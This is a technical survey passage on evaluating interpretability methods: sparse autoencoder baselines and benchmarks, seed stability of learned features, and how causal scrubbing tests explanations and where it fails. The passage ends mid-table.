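The soft-frozen decoder is a weaker control than a fully random one, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction r, perpendicular to the direction f of some feature. The latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which raises its cosine similarity with the feature from 0 to 0.6. Its encoder can also learn to fire exactly when the feature is present, so the latent could do very well on auto-interpretation and probing, which depend only on when a latent fires. The frozen decoder shares this weakness as a control, because its encoder is also free to learn.

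Korznikov and colleagues estimate a chance of less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ that any of the 73,728 random starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature. This makes accurate write directions implausible but does not rule out partly accurate ones. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees. Variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the score for one-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the score for causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

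*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) used the same kind of control in an ablation-based test. A trained dictionary beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 but a soft-frozen one by only 1.2. The result depended on how strict the limit was. The paper attributes most of the trained dictionary's advantage to its encoder. This fits the idea that a soft-frozen SAE does well because it has learned a good deal, even though its write directions are mostly random.

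### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which contain no learned computation. In the largest model, the auto-interpretation scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was larger in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

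The scores may reflect structure in the text. Even a random transformer gives each token its own vector and passes it along the residual stream, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires only on the word "file". A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* noted that these single-token latents are the easiest kind to describe and predict, which could explain the similar scores.

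Two of Heap and colleagues' other results support this. When they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, auto-interpretation scores fell to nearly chance level. They also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract features, but in random networks it stayed low.

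Random networks may also preserve or create sparse structure. If an activation vector is a sum of sparse features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse features in new directions. Heap and colleagues found that a small random MLP could also create sparse structure, since its outputs were fairly easy to describe sparsely even when its inputs were Gaussian noise. They leave open how much each process contributes to the scores.

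These explanations are compatible. A latent for "file" in a random transformer correctly reflects information in the activations, but not anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that SAEs find more than such latents in trained networks.

### The 2026 audit of SAEBench

If random parts make little difference to a score, the test itself may be too noisy or too easy. Chanin audited six SAEBench tests for these problems. He reran each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, recorded the scores of several SAEs throughout training, and compared scores on synthetic data with how well the SAEs had recovered the known features.

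Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) did worst. SCR trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then removes the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. TPP removes the latents most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks that this harms the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for others. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

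The table shows one public SAE's score on each test and the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level. The correlations come from 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data.

| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with feature recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
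| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 | Not testable |
| RAVEL (overall) | 0.706 | 0.004 | Not testable |

The positive correlations for SCR and TPP are misleading. Chanin built a perfect SAE out of the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it on SCR when 10 latents were removed. TPP correlated even more strongly with recovery when the tested features were too rare for the SAEs to have learned. With 10 latents removed, TPP did not correlate with recovery. Auto-interpretation needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin could not check either against known features.

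Sparse probing scores tracked recovery fairly well, but the test was too easy. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, though their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A version called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, was the most reliable test in the audit.

Small design changes were harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction.

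The fully trained SAE beat the SAE with a frozen decoder by 0.029 on one-latent probing, which is less than the 0.035 difference that Chanin considers reliable for single runs on a similar SAE. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three seeds, but a near-tie on such a noisy test is still weak evidence that the two SAEs are equally good.

### Different seeds, different latents

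If SAEs found a network's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the SAEs' latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the read and the write directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even among nine of these smaller SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the others.

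The unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear descriptions. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore lack interpretable latents that another has. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

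Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reach a less pessimistic conclusion. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and compared only the write directions, which is a looser criterion. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Removing some of the stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

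The unstable latents' individual directions changed from seed to seed, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data by crowding 20 features into a plane. Many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane, and the SAEs learned a different set each time. A latent for one of these features therefore reappeared only about 25% of the time, while latents for the 80 features outside the plane reappeared almost every time.

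Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 could still achieve high interpretability scores, but their share of stable latents collapsed. This is good evidence that SAEs pick up some of the structure that training creates. SAEs can score highly on benchmarks while missing most of a network's features, but this does not mean that all their latents are artefacts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

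Stability is also a limited test, because SAEs trained from every seed may learn the same wrong latent if the training objective rewards absorption. In both seed studies, the most stable SAEs were ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total strength, the same penalty that rewards absorption in the "short" example.

### A language model with known parts

Synthetic vectors are a poor substitute for language, but the true features of real language models are unknown. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore trained a small language model with known components on children's stories. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active at each position contribute to the output. Each layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, matching the assumption behind SAEs. The neurons are also easy to interpret, with an average auto-interpretation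 score of 0.87, compared with 0.61 in an ordinary transformer with the same loss.

They trained an SAE on the output of the middle MLP and a transcoder for the same MLP. Both had 8,192 latents with 8 active at a time, so either could in principle have learned the true directions exactly. The SAE latent closest to each neuron's write direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 with it, compared with 0.71 for the transcoder. The closest of 8,192 random directions would average about 0.24 in a space of this size. The SAE had therefore learned something about the true directions but was far from recovering all of them. The transcoder did not recover them all either, even though its normalised squared error was only 0.01.

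The three researchers argue that an SAE can represent a layer's outputs with any convenient set of directions, while a transcoder must also compute from the input which directions to use. The transcoder's advantage could instead come from having the same form as this unusual MLP. They tested this by training transcoders and SAEs with 4 or 16 active latents, and with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. The transcoder scored higher every time, for example 0.66 against 0.38 with 4 active latents.

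These variations make the match with the MLP less exact, but every transcoder was still a wide layer with few active units, like the MLP it was imitating. Most language models have much denser MLPs. In another experiment, the researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. It copied the outputs fairly closely, with a normalised squared error of 0.078, but each dense neuron combined the roles of roughly 150 sparse ones. A sparse transcoder for that dense MLP would have to compute the outputs differently from the MLP itself.

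## How does causal scrubbing test an explanation?

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to test a complete account of how a network does a task, covering which parts matter, what each computes and how they combine. Loss-recovery scores test only a decomposition's reconstructions, and benchmarks test only its latents, one or a few at a time.

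Any explanation of a network implies that certain changes inside it are harmless. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a node that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If that is all the node does, then when the input is 4, replacing the node's value with its value for 10 should not affect the network's performance. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can at once and measures how well the network still performs.

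### The three parts of a hypothesis

Chan and colleagues write a hypothesis as three things:

- G is the network's computational graph, a diagram in which each node is a computation and each edge carries one node's result to another. It usually includes the calculation of the loss, so the correct answer is one of its inputs.
- I is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute things that people can understand, such as whether a number is above 3.
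- c is the correspondence, which pairs each node of I with a node of G.

Each node of I must correspond to a different node of G, and wherever two nodes of I share an edge, their counterparts in G must share one too. Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a counterpart in I is unimportant. Researchers may redraw G in any way, for example by splitting a layer's output into two terms, as long as the new graph gives the same result as the network on every input in the dataset.

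The correspondence pairs nodes of I with nodes of G, but it does not specify which activation stands for "above 3". The test therefore checks the weaker claim that two inputs with the same value at a node of I have interchangeable activations at the paired node of G.

### One run with actual numbers

Chan and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a network that receives three numbers and a label, True or False. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers, node D reads A, B and C, and the loss compares D's output with the label. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is above 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of those two numbers is, while node C and the third number are unimportant.

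The algorithm picks a reference input at random and works backwards from the output. In the run below, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) come from Chan and colleagues' example, and the other inputs are invented.

1. The reference input is (5, 6, 7), with the label True. The run will use this label to calculate the loss.
2. D needs an input that agrees with the reference on whether either of the first two numbers is above 3. The algorithm picks (8, 0, 4), which qualifies because 8 is above 3.
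3. A needs an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is above 3. The algorithm picks (4, 1, 9) and gives A the 4. A's other two numbers are unimportant, so they come from a random input, (2, 7, 1). A therefore runs on 4, 7 and 1.
4. B needs an input whose second number, like the 0 in (8, 0, 4), is not above 3. The algorithm picks (6, 2, 5) and gives B the 2. The other two numbers come from another random input, (1, 3, 8), so B runs on 1, 2 and 8.
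5. C is unimportant, so it runs on a random input, (0, 9, 6).
6. D combines these values of A, B and C, and the loss compares its output with the label True.

On the reference input, both numbers were above 3. In the scrubbed run, A receives a number above 3 and B does not. The hypothesis permits this because D should give the same answer in both runs. If B actually computed something else, or if D also relied on C, the scrubbed network would tend to make more mistakes. The algorithm repeats the procedure for many reference inputs and averages the loss.

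Researchers more commonly test a circuit (a set of parts that supposedly performs a task) by ablating everything outside it and leaving the inside unchanged. Causal scrubbing also changes the inside. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the algorithm as intervening on every connection in the network. This takes a lot of compute, because the algorithm follows each path back from the output separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

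### What the swaps keep and what they break

In the run above, A and B received different second numbers. Chan and colleagues describe this by imagining a separate copy of the input for every path through the network. They prove two results about how causal scrubbing fills in these copies.

The swaps preserve how often each combination of values arrives at each node of I. If "first number above 3" and "second number above 3" are both true on 20% of ordinary inputs, they are both true at D in 20% of scrubbed runs. Subject to that condition, causal scrubbing makes the copies as random as possible by sampling from the distribution with maximum entropy, a measure of randomness.

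Suppose the first two numbers are always equal in the data, as in (5, 5, 7) and (2, 2, 4). The two conditions are then always both true or both false, and scrubbing preserves this match. But A may receive a 5 while B receives an 8, a pair that never occurs in the data. If the network relies on the two numbers being equal, its performance may suffer. The maximum-entropy result means that scrubbing breaks every statistical link between the copies except the links the hypothesis requires.

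### Why take values from other inputs?

Chan and colleagues prefer to replace an unimportant node's value with its value on a random input, although setting it to zero or to its average would be simpler. They prefer this because they take "unimportant" to mean that the node carries no information about the current input that the task requires. Later nodes may still depend on its values staying in their usual range, and a huge number in its place would wreck most networks. A value from a random input stays in that range but has no connection with the current answer.

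Replacing activations with zero or their average can distort the result in either direction. Chan and colleagues imagine a network whose estimates of a quantity happen to be larger when an irrelevant module is set to its average. Mean ablation then increases the error on inputs where the network usually overestimates, which makes the module look useful, and reduces the error on inputs where it usually underestimates.

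Their other example is a network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen parts of the network to zero during training, so that it learns to work without them. This network normally uses M1 and M2, but if M2 is zero it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Suppose M2's average is also zero. Both zero ablation and mean ablation then make the network switch to M3, and M2 seems not to matter. Resampling gives M2 an ordinary value from a different input. This doesn't trigger the switch to M3, so the network uses the wrong value and does much worse.

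OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation. It reports circuits in small models whose weights are mostly zero, and concedes that these circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early tests, even the requirement to resample the unimportant nodes was much harder to meet than mean ablation. The paper argues that an unnatural average can affect the result only if the circuit depends on parts that are supposed to be irrelevant, and that it will then usually harm performance. Mean ablation should therefore seldom make an explanation look better than it is. The researchers also ablated each circuit and confirmed that the rest of the model could not do the task.

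That check would not catch the mistake in the three-module example. Suppose someone wrongly claims that the circuit consists of M1 and M3. The claim passes both tests. M1 and M3 do the task well when M2 is set to its average of zero, and the network fails when M1 and M3 are ablated because it depends on M1. Chan and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat unrealistic, though, and it only works if the network has a backup that responds to M2's average value.

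### The score

Chan and colleagues turn the average loss of the scrubbed network into a percentage:

score = (E_scrubbed − E_randomised) / (E_model − E_randomised)

E_model is the intact network's average loss. E_randomised is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs, so that each is compared with the label of a random input. The score uses the loss-recovery formula with a different baseline. Shuffling corresponds to the least informative hypothesis, that the network's output is unrelated to its input. The score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and Chan and colleagues warn against reading it as a true fraction.

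Causal scrubbing ultimately measures only how well the scrubbed network preserves the original's loss. "Causal Scrubbing: A Method for Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses" considers comparing the two networks' outputs in more detail, but rejects this because a full match would require explaining any noise in the outputs and still would not prove the claims about the network's internals. The test is stricter than an ordinary loss-recovery test because the loss has to stay low while the algorithm swaps activations throughout the network.

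### Checking parentheses

Chan and colleagues first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. It classified 99.99% of their random strings correctly. They had already studied the network by hand and believed that its answers came mostly from three attention heads. Two "counting heads" check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones. A "depth head" checks from right to left that the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones. A string is balanced if it passes both checks.

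Suppose the reference string is `(())`, which is balanced. A counting head's output can come from `())(()`, which starts correctly and has three of each kind. The depth head's output can come from `()))`, which has too many closing parentheses but passes the depth check. Every other direct input to the network's final step comes from a random string. Neither of the two chosen strings is balanced, but if the explanation is right, the scrubbed network should still output "balanced".

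Chan and colleagues first claimed only that the counting heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses. This explanation scored 88%. Adding the condition about the first parenthesis raised the score to 93%, but one could not tell from the 88% alone that a condition was missing.

They then added claims about where the heads get their information. The counting heads supposedly rely on the first parenthesis and on the output of an earlier head, which computes the proportion of opening parentheses in the string. The depth head supposedly receives a separate pass-or-fail result for each position.

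| Hypothesis | Loss | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| What the three heads check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus the counting heads' sources | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, plus the depth head's sources | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All the claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score falls as the claims become more specific, because each new claim permits more swaps. The full hypothesis combines up to 51 different strings in one run. The depth head is especially easy to disrupt because it detects a failure at any position, and each position's information now comes from a different string. A single misleading position can change the answer to "unbalanced". The first version of the claim about this head scored 77%. Chan and colleagues raised the score to 84% by accounting for the earlier head's slight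 attention to previous positions, in addition to its main attention to the current and later ones.

The shuffled baseline inflates these percentages. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26 would have a loss of 0.57, less than half that of the scrubbed network under the full hypothesis. With this program as the baseline, the full hypothesis would have a negative score and the 93% would shrink to about 48%. The accuracy figures are more favourable, since the scrubbed network is right on 82% of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. The scrubbed network could have both a high loss and fairly good accuracy if it remains very confident when it is wrong, because confident mistakes greatly increase the loss.

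### Induction heads

The other experiment, which *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes in full, tested a well-known explanation of how language models continue repeated phrases. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. It splits the name "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If a text has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and has now reached "Mrs. Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "urs" and predicts the token that followed it, "ley".

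An attention head does this by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position, then copying information from the value vectors at the positions that match best. In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer labels each token with the token before it. The induction head's key comes only from this "previous-token head", so the key at "ley" records that "urs" came before. The query and the value come only from the tokens themselves.

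The researchers measured the loss on tokens after which induction tends to help. Resampling the outputs of the model's two induction heads raised this loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores below are shares of that 0.053 difference, so they aren't comparable with the scores for the parenthesis network. The first three columns of figures show the results of testing the claims about the query, the key and the value separately.

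| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the first layer's average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard explanation recovered only 35%. The first refinement concerned the other heads in the first layer, which on average attend quite strongly to the current or previous token. This changes each token's vector predictably, and the induction heads could have learned to account for the change. The new hypothesis included these average effects, but the first layer's attention patterns still came from a different text.

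Next, the researchers allowed the query and the key to depend on the current token and the two before it. This lets an induction head respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" do.

The score was still only 76%, partly because averages described some heads badly. Three first-layer heads often attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, wherever these occur in the text. Leaving those three heads and the previous-token head intact raised the score to 91%, but meant giving up specific claims about what they do.

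The last step in the table restored some of those claims. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same vector, so attending to a copy has the same effect as attending to the token itself. The researchers treated the output of each of the three heads as the sum of an error term and the output the head would produce if it attended only to the current token. They took the error term from a different text, scrubbed the previous-token head as before, and got a score of 86%. A further refinement for tokens where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as those after quotation marks, raised the score to 89%.

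The standard explanation can score 35% and still describe something the heads do. *some common confusion about induction heads* argues that it is probably the best short description of them, but that the heads also use many other paths whose function is unclear.

It is harder to decide how high a score needs to be. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, wrote in the discussion of *Causal Scrubbing*, the online write-up from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, where the method was developed, that he had been wrong to think he knew what the scores meant. A score of 95% would have inclined him to accept an explanation as basically correct, but he could not tell whether explanations with much lower scores were good enough to be useful. He suggested judging them by whether they help with some further task, such as finding inputs that fool the network. The low scores were later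 one reason the team gave up interpretability research.

### Testing a feature decomposition

Causal scrubbing can test an SAE or a transcoder too. For a transcoder f, the researcher redraws the MLP layer as a sum:

MLP(x) = f(x) + [MLP(x) − f(x)]

This is true of any f, however inaccurate, so the redrawn network gives the same outputs as the original. The part in square brackets is the remainder, or reconstruction error. For an SAE, the sum is the reconstruction of the activation vector plus the reconstruction error.

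The simplest hypothesis is that the remainder is unimportant. Causal scrubbing tests this by keeping f(x) for the current text and adding the remainder from a random text. An ordinary loss-recovery test passes on f(x) alone, which is zero ablation of the remainder. Suppose one number in the layer's output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, leaving a remainder of 2. On another text, the remainder is −1. Later layers receive 8 in the loss-recovery test and 7 (8 − 1) in causal scrubbing.

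Chan and colleagues consider resampling the remainder more informative than deleting it. It isn't always the stricter test. If r is the current remainder and r′ is one from another text, deletion changes the layer's output by r and resampling changes it by r − r′. The average squared sizes of these changes are:

deletion: E|r|²

resampling: 2E|r|² − 2|E r|²

If the remainders average to zero, resampling doubles the squared error compared with deletion. If the remainder is the same on every text, resampling changes nothing, while deletion removes a constant that later layers may rely on. Resampling is a particularly hard test when the remainder contains features the network uses, because it then adds another text's features to the current one.

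The parenthesis experiment included a small test of this kind. One head computes the proportion p of opening parentheses, and Chan and colleagues predicted its output as (2p − 1)v, where v is a fixed direction, which makes this a decomposition with a single part. They took the predicted term from strings that gave the same result on the counting check, and the remainder from any string. The score stayed at 88%, so the remainder did not seem to matter. But replacing the head's whole output with its output on a random string had only lowered the score to 84%, so the experiment could hardly have shown that any part of the output mattered.

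If the hypothesis is only about the remainder, causal scrubbing tests little more than an ordinary loss-recovery score does. The test is stricter when the researcher also makes claims about individual latents, which is possible because f(x) is a sum of the latents' contributions.

Suppose someone claims that only latents 12 and 40 matter when a model chooses between French and English quotation marks. Scrubbing keeps the activations of those two and replaces all the others with their values on a random text. By default, unimportant inputs to the same node come from the same text, so the other latents keep their usual combinations. A researcher who thinks these combinations don't matter can test that more specific claim by drawing each of the other latents from a different text.

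The researcher can also test a claim about a latent's role in the model. If latent 12 matters only because it represents that a passage is French, replacing its strength with its strength on another French passage should not lower the score. The swap might change the strength from 1.5 to 9. If later layers use that difference, the score will fall, even though the latent fires on exactly the right texts. An ordinary loss-recovery test would not detect this problem, because it leaves every latent at its actual strength and never uses the description.

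*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* makes the same point about SAEs: a full account of a latent has to explain its strength or claim that the strength doesn't matter. The OpenAI researchers tested whether the nodes in their circuits could work with only two values each. This often succeeded, but some nodes clearly needed more. One node in a circuit for counting brackets had three meaningful values, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. A causal scrubbing hypothesis could handle this by allowing swaps only within each of the three groups. But if the exact strength matters, hardly any other text will match the current one, and the test will have almost no swaps to make.

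Causal scrubbing treats each path separately, so it can also test claims about connections. For example, the claim might be that latent 12 matters to the query of one later attention head but not to its value. The algorithm would then keep the latent's meaning on the path to the query and use a random text on the path to the value.

None of these swaps tests how the MLP computes its output. In the redrawn graph, the transcoder computes f(x), and the original MLP appears only in the remainder. When the remainder comes from another text, the MLP never processes the current one. A high score would show that f(x) contains what the task needs from the layer, but the MLP could still compute it in a completely different way. Chan and colleagues describe the freedom to redraw the network as one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach. To test the layer's own computation, the hypothesis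 would need to include nodes inside the MLP, such as groups of neurons, with a claim about what each does.

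## Which false explanations pass causal scrubbing?

A poor explanation can get a high score even when the network has not been redrawn. When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, it warned that the method is not guaranteed to reject a false hypothesis. If a hypothesis is true, the swaps it permits should leave the average loss unchanged, but a false hypothesis can lead to the same prediction, and the prediction can turn out to be right. One of the inventors later wished they had presented the method as a way to work out one strong prediction of a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with the truth, rather than as a test of hypotheses.

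### Errors that cancel out

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) applies the algorithm to small programs whose workings are known. One program takes a list of numbers in which the last is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the others lie between 0 and 9. It should return the sum of the list but always returns the sum plus 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number.

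Under this hypothesis, scrubbing replaces the last number with one from a random list. In half of the runs, the replacement is the same number and the error stays at 2. In a quarter, −1 replaces 1, which lowers the output by 2 and happens to make it correct. In the other quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error grows to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. With shuffled labels, the error was 6.0.

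This kind of cancellation can happen only if the network makes mistakes, since otherwise no swap could improve its answers. It also depends on the loss function. With squared error, the intact program would have a loss of 4 and the scrubbed one a loss of (0 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 6, which would count against the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing with a false hypothesis can even improve a network's performance. Chan and colleagues imagine a network that must guess the last bit of a scrambled code, a bit it cannot compute. In easy mode, a right guess gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores zero. The best policy is to guess in easy mode and decline in hard mode, which averages 0.25 points if the modes are equally common.

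Now suppose the hypothesis is that the network gives the correct answer in hard mode. If the correct answer in a hard round is 1, scrubbing may use the network's output from any round in which it supposedly answers 1. Half of these are easy rounds in which it guessed 1. The scrubbed network therefore answers half the hard rounds, always correctly. It also declines half the easy rounds, but this lowers the score only slightly. Its average score rises to about 2.6 points because the hypothesis lets scrubbing use the correct answers to choose the swaps.

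### Features that always occur together

Causal scrubbing uses a feature only to sort inputs into sets whose members are treated as interchangeable. Suppose the network that refuses requests when a text mentions certain demographic groups is tested on 1,000 texts, of which 200 are toxic, and the same 200 mention those groups. The hypotheses "this node detects toxicity" and "this node detects mentions of those groups" then permit the same swaps and get the same score, though only the second is true.

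An imperfect correlation can hide the mistake almost as well. Suppose two of the toxic texts do not mention the groups and two of the harmless ones do. Under the toxicity hypothesis, a swap pairs a text that mentions the groups with one that doesn't in only about 0.8% of runs. The algorithm draws only on the dataset it receives, so the researcher has to add any further texts that separate the two features.

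The same restriction makes some very specific hypotheses untestable. Redwood Research gives the example of a claim about texts with a particular first name at three positions and a particular surname at three others. There is probably only one such text on the web, so the algorithm would have nothing to swap it with.

### Explanations that say too little

Scheurer and colleagues also built a program that receives two whole numbers from 1 to 9, x₀ and x₁, and checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. They tested the hypothesis that it checks whether x₀ is greater than x₁, and the scrubbed loss was zero. The hypothesis is strictly true, because its single node describes only the output of a whole stretch of the program. But it is easy to misread as a description of the program's steps, which can lead to wrong predictions for inputs outside the tested range. Given 2 and −1, the program would answer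 "no", because 1/2 is not less than −1, even though 2 is greater than −1.

The least informative hypothesis is that everything in the network matters. It permits no swaps, so the scrubbed network is the same as the intact one and scores 100%. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, describe a version that looks more like an explanation, in which every node of the interpretation passes on the whole input. Of the methods they compare, only causal scrubbing accepts it. They also point out that checking only the final output can't reveal invented steps that don't affect it. For instance, if a network's output is constant, an interpretation can include any intermediate steps and still pass.

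One remedy is to penalise large explanations. Researchers at Redwood experimented with a penalty for each dimension of the residual stream that an explanation used. *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* includes a minimality test, which checks whether a circuit has parts it doesn't need. A published circuit for completing Python documentation passed. But removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits in the study made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

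Another remedy is to name intermediate steps in the hypothesis, so that scrubbing can distinguish between two methods with the same output. Suppose a network sorts four numbers by mergesort, sorting the first two and the last two separately and then merging the pairs. The hypothesis that it sorts the list would pass whether the network used mergesort or quicksort, which starts by separating the items smaller than the first item from the larger ones.

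Suppose a researcher claims that the network uses quicksort and that a certain node holds the items smaller than the first item. The node actually holds the first two numbers in sorted order. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, the smaller items are 1 and 2, so the hypothesis permits a swap with 3, 4, 1, 2, which has the same smaller items. The swap changes the node's value from (1, 3) to (3, 4). If the network merges this with the other pair from the original list, (2, 4), it returns 2, 3, 4, 4 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4.

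Scheurer and colleagues confirmed the principle on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The squared error was zero for the true order and about the same for the order that only swapped the first two digits, which leaves every partial sum unchanged. It rose as the hypotheses got more of the steps wrong, towards the 68.2 measured with random labels. The original ambiguity remains within each named step, however, because the hypothesis specifies what the step computes from its inputs but not how the network computes it.

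### Leaving out parts that hurt performance

Some parts of a network counteract others. In indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name, some attention heads in GPT-2 small promote that name and others suppress it. Redwood Research suggests that such opposition is useful when a network relies on a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the counteracting parts only make the prediction worse.

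An incomplete explanation can pass causal scrubbing when the effects of the components it omits cancel out. Suppose a network prefers the right name by 3 points. The rule in the hypothesis adds 3, one omitted head subtracts 1, and another adds 1. Scrubbing gives the two omitted heads values from random texts, which favour neither name on average. The average preference is still 3, because removing the first head's effect raises it by 1 and removing the second's lowers it by 1.

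Offsetting effects of this size occur in trained networks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed the main heads that promote the right name in GPT-2 small. A group of backup heads roughly tripled its contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the network's margin in favour of the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The drop in the margin alone therefore greatly understates the main heads' contribution.

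The last failure occurs when scrubbing reduces noise in the network's output, because this gain can make up for a real omission elsewhere in the explanation. Chan and colleagues consider a network that should compute x₁² + x₂² but has only one neuron for both numbers. The neuron squares their sum, which produces an unwanted extra term, 2x₁x₂. If this term is equally likely to be 2 or −2, it adds 4 to the mean squared error. A researcher can rewrite the term as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂ without changing what the network computes, call both halves unimportant, and take each from a different random input. The halves then sum to 2, 0, 0 or −2 with equal probability, which adds only 2 to the mean squared error.

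Chan and colleagues attribute both failures to hypotheses that are not specific enough. Each hypothesis omits a relationship that would lower the scrubbed network's performance if it were included. Chan and colleagues compare interpretability to other kinds of reasoning in which a further argument can overturn a good one.

### Which change should the test measure?

A commenter on the method's appendix proposed an example of cancellation that calls the choice of measure into question. In the example, a network has learned sin(x), but the researcher scores it on data whose labels are all 0. A false hypothesis changes the scrubbed network's output to cos(x). Both functions have a mean squared error of 0.5 over a full cycle, so the hypothesis scores 100% even though the two curves are quite different.

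One of the inventors replied that the researcher had asked the wrong question. With labels of 0, the test is a check on explanations of why the network does as badly as it does, and cos(x) does equally badly. To explain why the network computes sin(x), the researcher should measure the distance from sin(x) instead. The commenter objected that this isn't possible with a real network, because nobody knows in advance which function it computes. But the researcher can always compare the scrubbed output with the network's original output.

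Causal scrubbing normally compares two average losses. Researchers have proposed taking the change in loss on each input before averaging, or comparing the outputs directly, for example with the KL divergence. The table shows the result of each measure on the examples. The third row is a variation on the sine example, and the fourth comes from the inventor's reply. The last column uses absolute differences for the sum and squared differences for the sines.

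| What scrubbing does | Change in average loss | Average change in loss per input | Average difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|
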